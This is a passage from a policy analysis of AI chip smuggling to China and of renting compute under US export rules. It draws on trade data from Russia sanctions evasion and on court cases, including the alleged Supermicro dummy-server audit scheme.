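Researchers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, tried to measure the black market by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. These figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called their data patchy and likely unreliable. Two brokers may advertise the same servers, which would inflate the count, but the search would miss chips held by companies that arrange their own smuggling, since they have no reason to advertise.

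CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 by multiplying a plausible number of sellers by a plausible number of chips per seller. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

The most detailed later estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute by Epoch's estimate, and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The total excludes cloud rental.

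Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for false allegations and scaled up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, with a median of about 700,000, it extended the CNAS method to 2025 and added an allowance for chips that bypass black-market brokers.

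Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 in the list of allegations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 chips the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 could be in storage or have gone to lawful buyers, so the low end of Epoch's estimate for Megaspeed is zero.

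The share of smuggling that comes to light matters even more. Epoch assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. Dividing 282,000 by 80% gives about 350,000, and dividing it by 10% gives 2.8 million, before any discount for false allegations. The report contains no evidence that rules out either end of the range.

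ChinaTalk estimates smuggling at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million that overlaps heavily with Epoch's. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its model. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, because of a single indictment, in the Supermicro case.

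In September 2026, Epoch AI added evidence on chip smuggling through Malaysia. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion in chips being smuggled by that route. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all routes.

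Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. That is hard to maintain now, since Epoch's list includes a plea deal over 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. A better objection is that smuggled chips may be less useful than their number suggests. Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers could. Much of the trade also seems to move in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier cluster needs, though a buyer could order repeatedly.

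### From chips to training runs

The US government rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000 (2,250 × 16). At 8 bits it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

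The remote access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore 333 B200s, or 41 of Nvidia's usual eight-chip servers plus five chips. ChinaTalk's conversion of 2.5 H100s per B200 would put each chip's rating nearer 40,000 TPP and the threshold at about 300 chips. Most of the difference arises because Nvidia rates the B200s in its 72-chip racks about a tenth faster than those in ordinary servers.

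Training compute is the number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed a run achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40%, which is a fair middle value for large runs, one B200 working for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) performs:

2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^21 operations

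Multiplying by the number of chips gives the following, with 10^26 operations as a reference point.

| Cluster | B200s | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 45 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 86 days |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 18 months |
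| At the licence threshold | 333 | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 | over 10 years |

These figures assume that a customer devotes its whole cluster to one training run, which ByteDance in particular may not want to do. The other inputs matter less than the chip count but still affect the totals. INF Tech's total falls to 0.8 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation over 60 days and rises to 4 × 10^25 at 50% over 180 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double any of these numbers, though an 8-bit operation does somewhat less work than a 16-bit one.

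### What a frontier model needs

Developers usually keep training compute secret, but Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed some figures on 4 December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's later clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's initial training on text.

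A few days before Anthropic's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading frontier models with a higher figure, roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both claims could be true, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, and used 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for Fable 5.0. Nesov also suggested that training methods introduced in 2026 might allow a model of that quality to be trained with about 10^26.

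Tan's view that INF Tech's cluster was orders of magnitude too small for frontier training looks doubtful against these numbers. In 90 days its chips could perform about a sixth of 10^26 operations, which is less than one order of magnitude short of 10^26. They would fall short of Nesov's 3 × 10^26 by a factor of 19 and of Sacks's 10^27 by a factor of 62. Tan's claim is therefore roughly right only for the very largest models. It is wrong for most of the Claude models of 2026, and within several months the cluster could have trained any that took a few times 10^25 operations.

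That does not mean INF Tech could have built one of those models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A start-up without Anthropic's methods would need more compute for the same result, as well as chips for the experiments that come before a final run. But methods spread, and McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. A cluster that is too small now may therefore be large enough next year.

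Tan's point that the cluster was only big enough to fine-tune an existing model is also only limited reassurance. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically at the end of their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from later training. A company that starts from a strong model whose parameters are public could try to do the same without paying for the initial training.

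The suitcase incident in Malaysia involved far less compute. Even if its roughly 2,400 chips were H100s, they would perform only about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a month at 40% utilisation, a fortieth of 10^26.

### Many small contracts

A threshold in TPP limits how fast a customer can compute, but training a frontier model depends on the total number of operations, and the rule doesn't limit how long a rental can last. A customer at the threshold who trains for a year instead of 90 days gets about 10^25 operations, whichever model of chip the operator uses. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that safety regulation of large developers' models begin at that level.

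Supplying 10^26 operations would take 43 contracts at the threshold over 90 days, or 11 over a year. Over 90 days, a model that needed 10^25 operations would take five contracts, and one that needed 10^27 would take about 430. Losses from dividing the work would raise these numbers. If a fifth of the compute were lost, the 10^26 model would need 54 contracts over 90 days instead of 43.

Communication is the main limit on using separate sites as one cluster. The chips in a training run have to combine their results constantly, which is much slower between cities than inside a building. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned the sites and the network between them. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which distant groups of chips train separately and merge their results only occasionally,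 which cut communication several hundredfold. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fortieth of what one threshold contract supplies in 90 days. It showed that the method works over ordinary connections, but not that it works at the frontier.

Distance between sites therefore gives weaker protection than it once did. The rule's provision on linked data centres may well cover a run spread over connected sites, but officials would first have to find out about the run. Each operator knows only about its own contract, and BIS cannot add up rentals that nobody has to report. Requiring operators to report smaller rentals by the customer's ultimate parent company would let officials add them up, provided the operators identified the parents correctly.

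Much of an AI developer's work, such as running experiments and answering users' questions, can be split among sites that aren't linked. A company could move that work into small rentals, none of which would look like frontier training. It could then keep its largest cluster, perhaps one built from domestic or smuggled chips, for the main training run.

Dividing the work also has drawbacks for the customer, because each additional supplier adds another contract, another set of ownership checks and another operator who might refuse or report the request. Forty-three contracts would be much harder to keep secret than one, but five might not be.

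## Trade data on goods rerouted through neutral countries

Estimates of chip smuggling rest on a few court cases and a guess at how much smuggling goes undetected. Economists have much better data on banned goods rerouted to Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and other advanced economies banned a large share of their exports to Russia. China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and several of Russia's southern neighbours did not. Customs offices kept recording trade, so researchers can measure how much of the banned trade reached Russia through other countries.

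Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so many researchers use mirror statistics, adding up what other countries report selling to Russia. A few teams use Russian customs records of individual shipments.

### How much of the trade came back

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass from them to Russia with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov studied EU and British exports to these three countries in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025). They used monthly exports from 2017 to 2023 for every six-digit customs code, as they explain in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). They compared exports to the three countries with exports to the rest of the world, exports before the sanctions with those after, and sanctioned products with products that stayed legal. Comparing products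 separates evasion from ordinary growth, since a boom in Kazakh demand would raise imports of both kinds of product.

After March 2022, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries ran 25% to 45% higher than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to set up. Including American goods, the extra exports totaled about $5 billion over March to December of 2022 and 2023. That was less than 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia, although the three countries replaced more than half of the lost trade in over 450 product lines.

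About half of the extra goods never reached the country on their paperwork. European customs offices logged shipments to Armenia or the Kyrgyz Republic by way of Russia, but nobody at the other end logged their arrival. Recorded imports of one class of engine parts equalled 95% of recorded exports in 2021 and 17% in 2022. This was far rarer for goods bound for neighbours outside Russia's customs union, where the gap grew by about 6%, compared with about 60% for those inside it. Chupilkin and colleagues think this is because officials at the outer borders record whether goods leave. After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) through Russia in February 2023, the missing share of such goods fell relative to other products, but it did not disappear.

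The other estimates are higher because they count more routes. *Decision to leave* (2024), by the same three economists and Aleksandra Peeva, uses Russian records of individual imports, about 12 million for 2022 alone, which list the trademark and the seller. It counts a Western-branded phone as rerouted if a trader in a neutral country sold it, even if the phone was made in China and never passed through a sanctioning country. This trade replaced about a fifth of the lost direct sales of industrial and dual-use goods under Western brands. By mid-2023, traders in neutral countries handled close to 40% of Russia's imports of Western brands. The data omit most goods that entered through the customs union, so the fifth excludes much of the trade through Armenia and its neighbours.

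The broadest study is *Trade Sanctions* (2025), by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, who combined Russian customs data with a hand-built list of bans imposed by 35 countries. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to other imports, and imports of the same products from all countries fell by 27%. The team concluded that rerouting offset about half of the loss. Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost about 14% of their revenue, and firms in science and technology lost about 20%.

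The two teams disagree about what replaced the lost trade. Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all the growth in sanctioned imports from friendly countries was rerouting, and that two-thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries themselves. *Decision to leave* found that Russian buyers replaced more of the lost trade by switching to neutral brands (23% to 40%) than by buying Western brands through intermediaries. The equivalent question for China is whether a company that loses access to Nvidia chips looks for another route to them or buys from Huawei.

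### Chips and other battlefield goods

Sanctioning governments keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers need most, from processors to machine tools. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods was down by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had raised its need for them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

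China took over almost the whole trade in power converters, but Hong Kong replaced the sanctioning countries as the supplier of processors and other integrated circuits. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these are still Western chips shipped by a longer route. An earlier study by KSE Institute and the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) found that almost half of the military inputs Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 were produced on behalf of companies from sanctioning countries. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully made up for the lost exports in a third of sanctioned products but in two-thirds of strategic ones, so buyers seem to try hardest to get the goods that controls are most meant to stop.

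FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* summarises a working paper that put Russia's imports of high-priority goods at $12.5 billion in 2023, only 2% below the pre-war level. Higher prices may explain part of the difference between this estimate and those that show a large fall. The credit insurer Atradius cites KSE Institute's finding that between 2021 and 2023 the prices Russia paid for chips from two American companies rose 2.2 times for Analog Devices and 2.6 times for Texas Instruments. If prices had doubled across the whole list, the same spending would have bought half as many goods.

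Weaknesses in the data may explain the rest of the difference. Risinger and Hilgenstock had no figures from the UAE and only partial ones from Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. They estimate that their data still cover 97–98% of Russia's imports. That may be right, but trading partners have a reason to hide sales that could bring sanctions on them, and Hong Kong and the UAE are among the main suspected transit points. Mirror statistics also miss smuggling, and a six-digit customs code can include both banned and permitted goods.

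### The price gap that pays for rerouting

Economists usually measure prices in this trade by unit value, a shipment's value divided by its quantity. Estimates of how much more Russia pays Chinese sellers vary considerably.

| Source | What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, *Lost in transit* | Growth in China's prices to Russia for dual-use and industrial goods, against unsanctioned goods, to 2023 | 10–15% more |
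| Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* | Growth in China's prices to Russia for sanctioned goods, against other goods | 40–60% more |
| The Moscow Times (2025), on a Bank of Finland study | Growth in China's prices for export-controlled goods, 2021–2024 | 87% to Russia, 9% to other countries |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Price Russia paid China for battlefield goods in 2025, against what China's other customers paid | About 300% more |

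The first three rows measure how fast prices rose, while the last measures how high they are, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. Unit values can also rise without any markup when buyers switch to better models. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and average across products. They also found that Russia paid its suppliers as a whole less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. This is compatible with the 300% figure if China charges its other customers well below the world price.

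All the estimates show that prices rose. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that prices of sanctioned goods had increased, often drastically, even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. For example, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the unit price doubled.

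Trade through the customs union shows who collects the difference. The unit value of European goods sold to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose by about 3%, while the unit value of what those countries sold to Russia rose by about 70%. Some of that will be transport and a change in the mix of goods, but it leaves room for a handsome margin. A trader will reroute a good when:

price in the closed market − price in the open market > extra cost of the route + (chance of detection × loss if detected)

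Better enforcement makes rerouting riskier, so some traders drop out. The good then becomes scarcer in the closed market, and its price rises until it covers the remaining traders' risk. The trade shrinks, but it stops only if buyers won't pay the higher price.

Some traders also lose more than others if they are detected. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) found that Turkish firms sharply increased their sales to Russia at higher prices, asked for cash in advance and invoiced in lira instead of dollars. Turkish affiliates of Western multinationals responded much less or not at all, because they had more to lose. An earlier version of the study (Corsetti et al., 2025) estimated that these affiliates gave up $230 million of revenue a year, and that the risk to their reputation was equivalent to a tariff of up to 42%.

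Trade therefore moves towards whoever is least supervised. Chupilkin and colleagues tested this with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter. Banks on both sides must check who the customers are before they issue or confirm one. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the customs union were substantially larger for products that seldom need such letters. For products that often need them, the increase was small and, under one estimation method, not statistically significant. The test is indirect, because it is based on how much each type of product usually relies on bank finance, not on records of actual payments. It is still some of the best evidence in this literature that customer checks work when a regulated firm has to make them. Cash in advance, which the Turkish exporters preferred, avoids the letter of credit and its checks.

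### What the threat to foreign banks did

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order authorising secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, against banks that supported companies in Russia's defence industry (Tandon, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*, 2023). The law firm Akin Gump points out in *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) that a bank could lose access to the American financial system over a significant transaction even if it had not known what it was handling. The remote access rule is less strict because it requires "knowledge".

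Turkey's exports to Russia fell within weeks of the US tightening its sanctions. In January 2024, exports of electronics and electrical equipment were 48.8% lower than a year before, chemicals 41.1% lower and machinery 23.9% lower, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*. Fresh fruit and vegetables fell by 20.4%, so banks were evidently refusing harmless payments as well. Total exports were 34% lower in February than a year earlier (Hayatsever, 2024, *Turkey's Feb exports to Russia down 34% from year earlier*). They were still almost 30% down in June, and over the first half of the year they fell by 28.3% to $4.16 billion, according to official figures in Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024).

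The effect on China was smaller and shorter. Its exports to Russia fell by nearly 16% in March 2024, after major Chinese banks began restricting payments, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The newspaper also cites an anonymous businessman's estimate that banks were sending back about 80% of transactions. Exports fell by double digits again in April. *Russia's weak spot* (2024), by the Polish research institute OSW, shows that they then returned to the previous year's level and were 10% above it by August. Sales of lathes, machining centres and other sensitive goods also seem to have dropped.

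No comparable figure exists for the UAE. OSW reports that in late August 2024 banks there began rejecting payments for Chinese electronics when the end customer was Russian, so they were checking more than the company that was paying. Russia's total imports fell by 10% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, according to the analysis site Re:Russia (2024). In a later analysis, Re:Russia dates the recovery from mid-2024 and cautions that imports tended to follow the rouble, so the banks cannot account for all of the fall and recovery.

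Small banks near the Chinese border, with few links to the world financial system, took over some of the importers' payments from the big banks but lacked the capacity to handle them all. Some Russian companies opened subsidiaries with bank accounts in third countries, or hired intermediaries with no formal connection to Russia. Others used cash, cryptocurrency or gold. Exports from Georgia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Uzbekistan rose, while those from Turkey, Armenia and Kazakhstan fell by around a fifth. Small and medium-sized Russian companies suffered most, while large ones mostly coped.

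Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in China's price premium after the order, although a jump would be expected if the banks had made sanctioned goods much harder to get. The premium kept climbing gradually as Russia came to depend more on China. One explanation is that the threat delayed and diverted payments more than it cut off supply.

Even so, threatening banks reduced trade faster than most measures aimed at goods, and American officials did not have to find any shipments. The threat worked best on banks that needed dollars. Threatening to withhold Nvidia chips could work similarly on data centres, but an operator that wants no more chips is as hard to pressure as a small bank on the Chinese border that does not need dollars.

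### Which countries undermine sanctions

Russia after 2022 was an unusually large case of rerouting, and earlier studies give mixed results. Egorov and colleagues cite Bryan Early's book *Busted Sanctions* (2015) among the works that expect export sanctions to fail because buyers quickly find new suppliers and ways round the ban. Chupilkin and colleagues list several studies that found little or no sign of such evasion, including one on small-arms embargoes and the neighbours of the countries under them. They also cite one that found EU food entering Russia through Belarus after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and banned the food. Perhaps narrow sanctions leave too small a price gap to attract many traders.

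Chupilkin and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Yang and others that found trade under sanctions also moving to other advanced economies and the sanctioning country's close allies. Allies often make similar goods, and the sanctioning country may be reluctant to punish them. This could hardly happen with Russia, because nearly every advanced economy joined the sanctions. Compute controls are more exposed to this kind of rerouting. Tencent's large rental was with a cloud provider in Japan. The remote access rule covers Japanese data centres too, but Washington may hesitate to threaten Japan with the import restrictions it has in mind for countries that "tolerate evasion".

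Small countries have a simpler motive, because the trade is large relative to their economies. The additional trade from advanced economies through Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic in 2022 was equivalent to 8–11% of their GDP at an annual rate. Including additional Chinese and Turkish goods raises the figure for the Kyrgyz Republic to as much as 90%. The think tank Brookings calls these exports "a rounding error" for Germany and Italy. A host government that stops the trade therefore bears most of the economic loss from a policy it did not choose, as Malaysia would if it turned away the Chinese half of its data centre business.

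The United States has been willing to sanction parties in third countries. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that 17% of the names on US sanctions lists for Russia were neither Russian nor located in Russia, and most of those were in China, the UAE and Turkey.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Chips for frontier training should be easier to control than most of the goods Russia buys. One company designs most of them, whereas dozens of countries make bearings and converters. Frontier training also needs thousands of chips working as one cluster, in one place with a large power supply, while a trader can spread laptops and vehicle parts over thousands of consignments. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster cost more than $2.5 billion, about half the value of the $5 billion in extra sanctioned goods that Western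 countries exported through the customs union.

The high value of chips also helps smugglers. At that order's price, one chip with its share of the rack costs about $69,000, and an eight-chip server about $556,000. A 25% premium, the average that *Decision to leave* found for Western-branded goods, would add about $140,000 per server, far more than the cost of freight. That margin favours small lots, which suit running models better than training them.

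Renting is a bigger problem for the comparison with Russia because it leaves no trade record. Every study of Russia depends on goods crossing a border, where at least one customs office records their code, value and destination. A Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Shanghai company declares the servers correctly when it imports them, and they stay in Malaysia. Comparing exports with imports, the method that exposed the missing engine parts, might reveal servers that never reached Malaysia, but it would not reveal the rental.

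Brookings was able to argue that the export boom to Central Asia was too large for local demand to explain. But a jump in Malaysia's server imports would not prove much about Chinese use, because its data centres also have American customers and customs figures don't show how many chips each group uses.

The price gap needed to cover the cost of rerouting could also be small for rented computing. A data center operator who rents to a hidden Chinese customer doesn't pay for a second journey or risk losing goods at customs. Goods lost in transit through Russia similarly avoided the cost of a trip to Central Asia and back. An operator with empty halls might accept the customer at the ordinary price, so even a researcher who could see rents might find no markup.

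Renting compute requires regular payments, which banks can monitor and customs officers cannot. Some banks will check who is behind the company paying, as shown by the UAE banks that refused payments for Russian end customers. But Russian importers registered subsidiaries abroad with their own bank accounts, and the Chinese developer in the suitcase case did the same in Kuala Lumpur. To the data centre's bank, the developer's rent would look like one Malaysian company paying another.

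Timing matters more for compute than for ball bearings because a 90-day training run could finish before officials understand a new route. Russia's importers lost a few months while new routes formed, and a few more while new payment channels formed, but the country's factories and army needed goods every month afterwards. If Chinese customers adapt as fast as Russian importers did in 2022, they would find ways around the remote access rule between mid-January and mid-March 2027, about when the first licence applications are due.

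## Diversion cases and the checks they beat

Trade figures show that goods took an indirect route, but not how they got past the seller, the auditor and the customs officer. Court papers and official statements about particular schemes are better evidence of that. One of the most instructive cases predates AI chips and involved nuclear equipment that passed through Malaysia and Dubai.

### Centrifuge parts through Dubai

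Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges, so the Libyan order needed a factory that could make parts in bulk. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, found one near Kuala Lumpur. According to a Malaysian police report published in February 2004, the factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made 14 kinds of aluminium component under a contract worth about RM13 million. It sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

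The parts faced hardly any checks. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exporting civilian goods that could serve a weapons programme, so nobody had to establish what a Dubai trader wanted with them. The factory said it had thought they were oil and gas equipment. According to the police, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for the network, supervised production and took his drawings and files with him when he left. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no comprehensive export control law either, and in Dubai the parts could be given new papers and loaded onto another ship.

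American and British intelligence agencies exposed the trade after following the network for years. In October 2003 they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found the centrifuge parts. Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA. Khan had been supplying Libya since 1997, so about six years passed before anyone publicly intercepted a shipment. Some of that delay was probably deliberate, because seizing one shipment would warn the rest of the network.

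The law changed more slowly. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports, transit and brokering of goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction. In 2007 BIS floated a new country group for "destinations of diversion concern", which many people took to be aimed at the UAE. The UAE passed its first export control law later that year, and BIS then dropped the idea. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, more than six years after the BBC China was intercepted and just before the prime minister went to a nuclear security summit in Washington.

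Under that act, American AI chips now need a permit to leave Malaysia. The Khan case therefore gave Malaysia the legal power to stop an export, but the engineers with the suitcases exported no hardware.

### ZTE and the promise it broke

Unlike Khan's suppliers, who faced almost no controls, ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker in Shenzhen, evaded strict ones for years. American law barred the company from sending American-made parts to Iran without a licence. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty in a Texas federal court and admitted shipping about $32 million of such goods there between 2010 and 2016. An American supplier selling to Shenzhen had little way of knowing that its parts would go into an Iranian phone network. Internal papers that BIS published in 2016 described how ZTE could sell to customers in embargoed countries through "cut-off" companies, so that its own name would not appear on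 the export.

Reuters broke the case in March 2012, when it described a packing list of more than 900 pages for equipment that ZTE had sold to Iran's main telecoms operator. The list itemised American brands. Two months later ZTE's general counsel in the United States told the FBI that colleagues had discussed hiding the evidence. ZTE paused its Iranian business, then resumed it during the investigation and hid this from its own defence lawyers. It also deleted records before forensic accountants hired by those lawyers could examine them. The accountants were an independent check, but they could test only the data ZTE gave them.

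The settlement came to about $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, provided the company kept its promises, and the court appointed a monitor. ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and to discipline 35 others by cutting their bonuses or reprimanding them. It assured BIS in letters of November 2016 and July 2017 that it had done so or was doing so. When BIS asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted it had paid nearly all of the 35 their full bonuses.

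BIS activated the ban in April 2018, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, because it could not build its products without American chips. President Trump then intervened on the company's behalf. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July, and the court extended its own monitor's term to 2022.

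The ban did in a month what five years of investigation and a billion-dollar penalty had not. It was also so severe that Washington withdrew it after three months. BIS may face the same difficulty if it has to carry out its threats against a large data-centre company in a friendly country. The false letters matter as much for host countries, because the remote access rule also relies on companies to report what they have checked. BIS discovered the letters were false by asking ZTE for payroll evidence, a simple request it could have made a year earlier.

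### Dummy servers

Between September 2001 and March 2003, the US server maker Supermicro exported servers and other equipment to Iran six times without the necessary licences, using a distributor in Dubai, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips*. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid about $455,000 to three government departments. The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

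In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with a much larger scheme of the same type. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped them to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that at least $510 million worth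 went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At the price per chip in ByteDance's Malaysian order, $510 million would buy about 7,300 B200s, three times as many as in INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia.

The timing fits the approach of new worldwide restrictions, which were due in mid-May 2025. Gerut quotes a text message in which Liaw allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to "run fast before May 13!" The deadline, announced four months ahead, gave both smugglers and lawful buyers a reason to hurry, so a rush of orders is a poor way to tell them apart.

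Supermicro's compliance staff did notice something. As Company-1's purchases grew, they put holds on shipments and ordered audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants got past each obstacle in turn:

- Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed.
- For an audit in late 2024, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff.
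- Chang also helped to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.
- For a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants filled warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun reckoned that the job would take about 100 people, plus forklift drivers and a shuttle bus.

The August audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and Sun reported that it had gone smoothly. According to the indictment, Supermicro's compliance worker was off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. The real servers were already in China. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days.

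BIS sent its own officer in December 2025 to check that the goods were at the location listed in the paperwork. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker got the dummies out again and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them between boxes and machines. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm. Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and prosecutors published stills from the footage.

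The trick worked because both inspections in effect counted labelled boxes, and a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the matching server is inside. Switching on a handful of machines would have exposed the replicas at once. Asking about electricity would have too, because 2,107 eight-chip servers of the latest type would draw around 28 megawatts before cooling, and a landlord or utility would know whether anyone was supplying it. It should also have seemed odd that a cloud company was keeping such sought-after computers boxed up in warehouses, but data centres often open late, and the false leases gave the auditors an innocent explanation.

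A more basic problem is that customer checks depend on the supplier wanting to know the truth, and one of Supermicro's founders was among the people accused of inventing the customer. A compliance officer can overrule a salesperson much more easily than a board member who is bringing in one of the company's largest accounts. Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, bringing it $99.7 million in revenue, and its purchases grew enormously after that.

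Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial has moved to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

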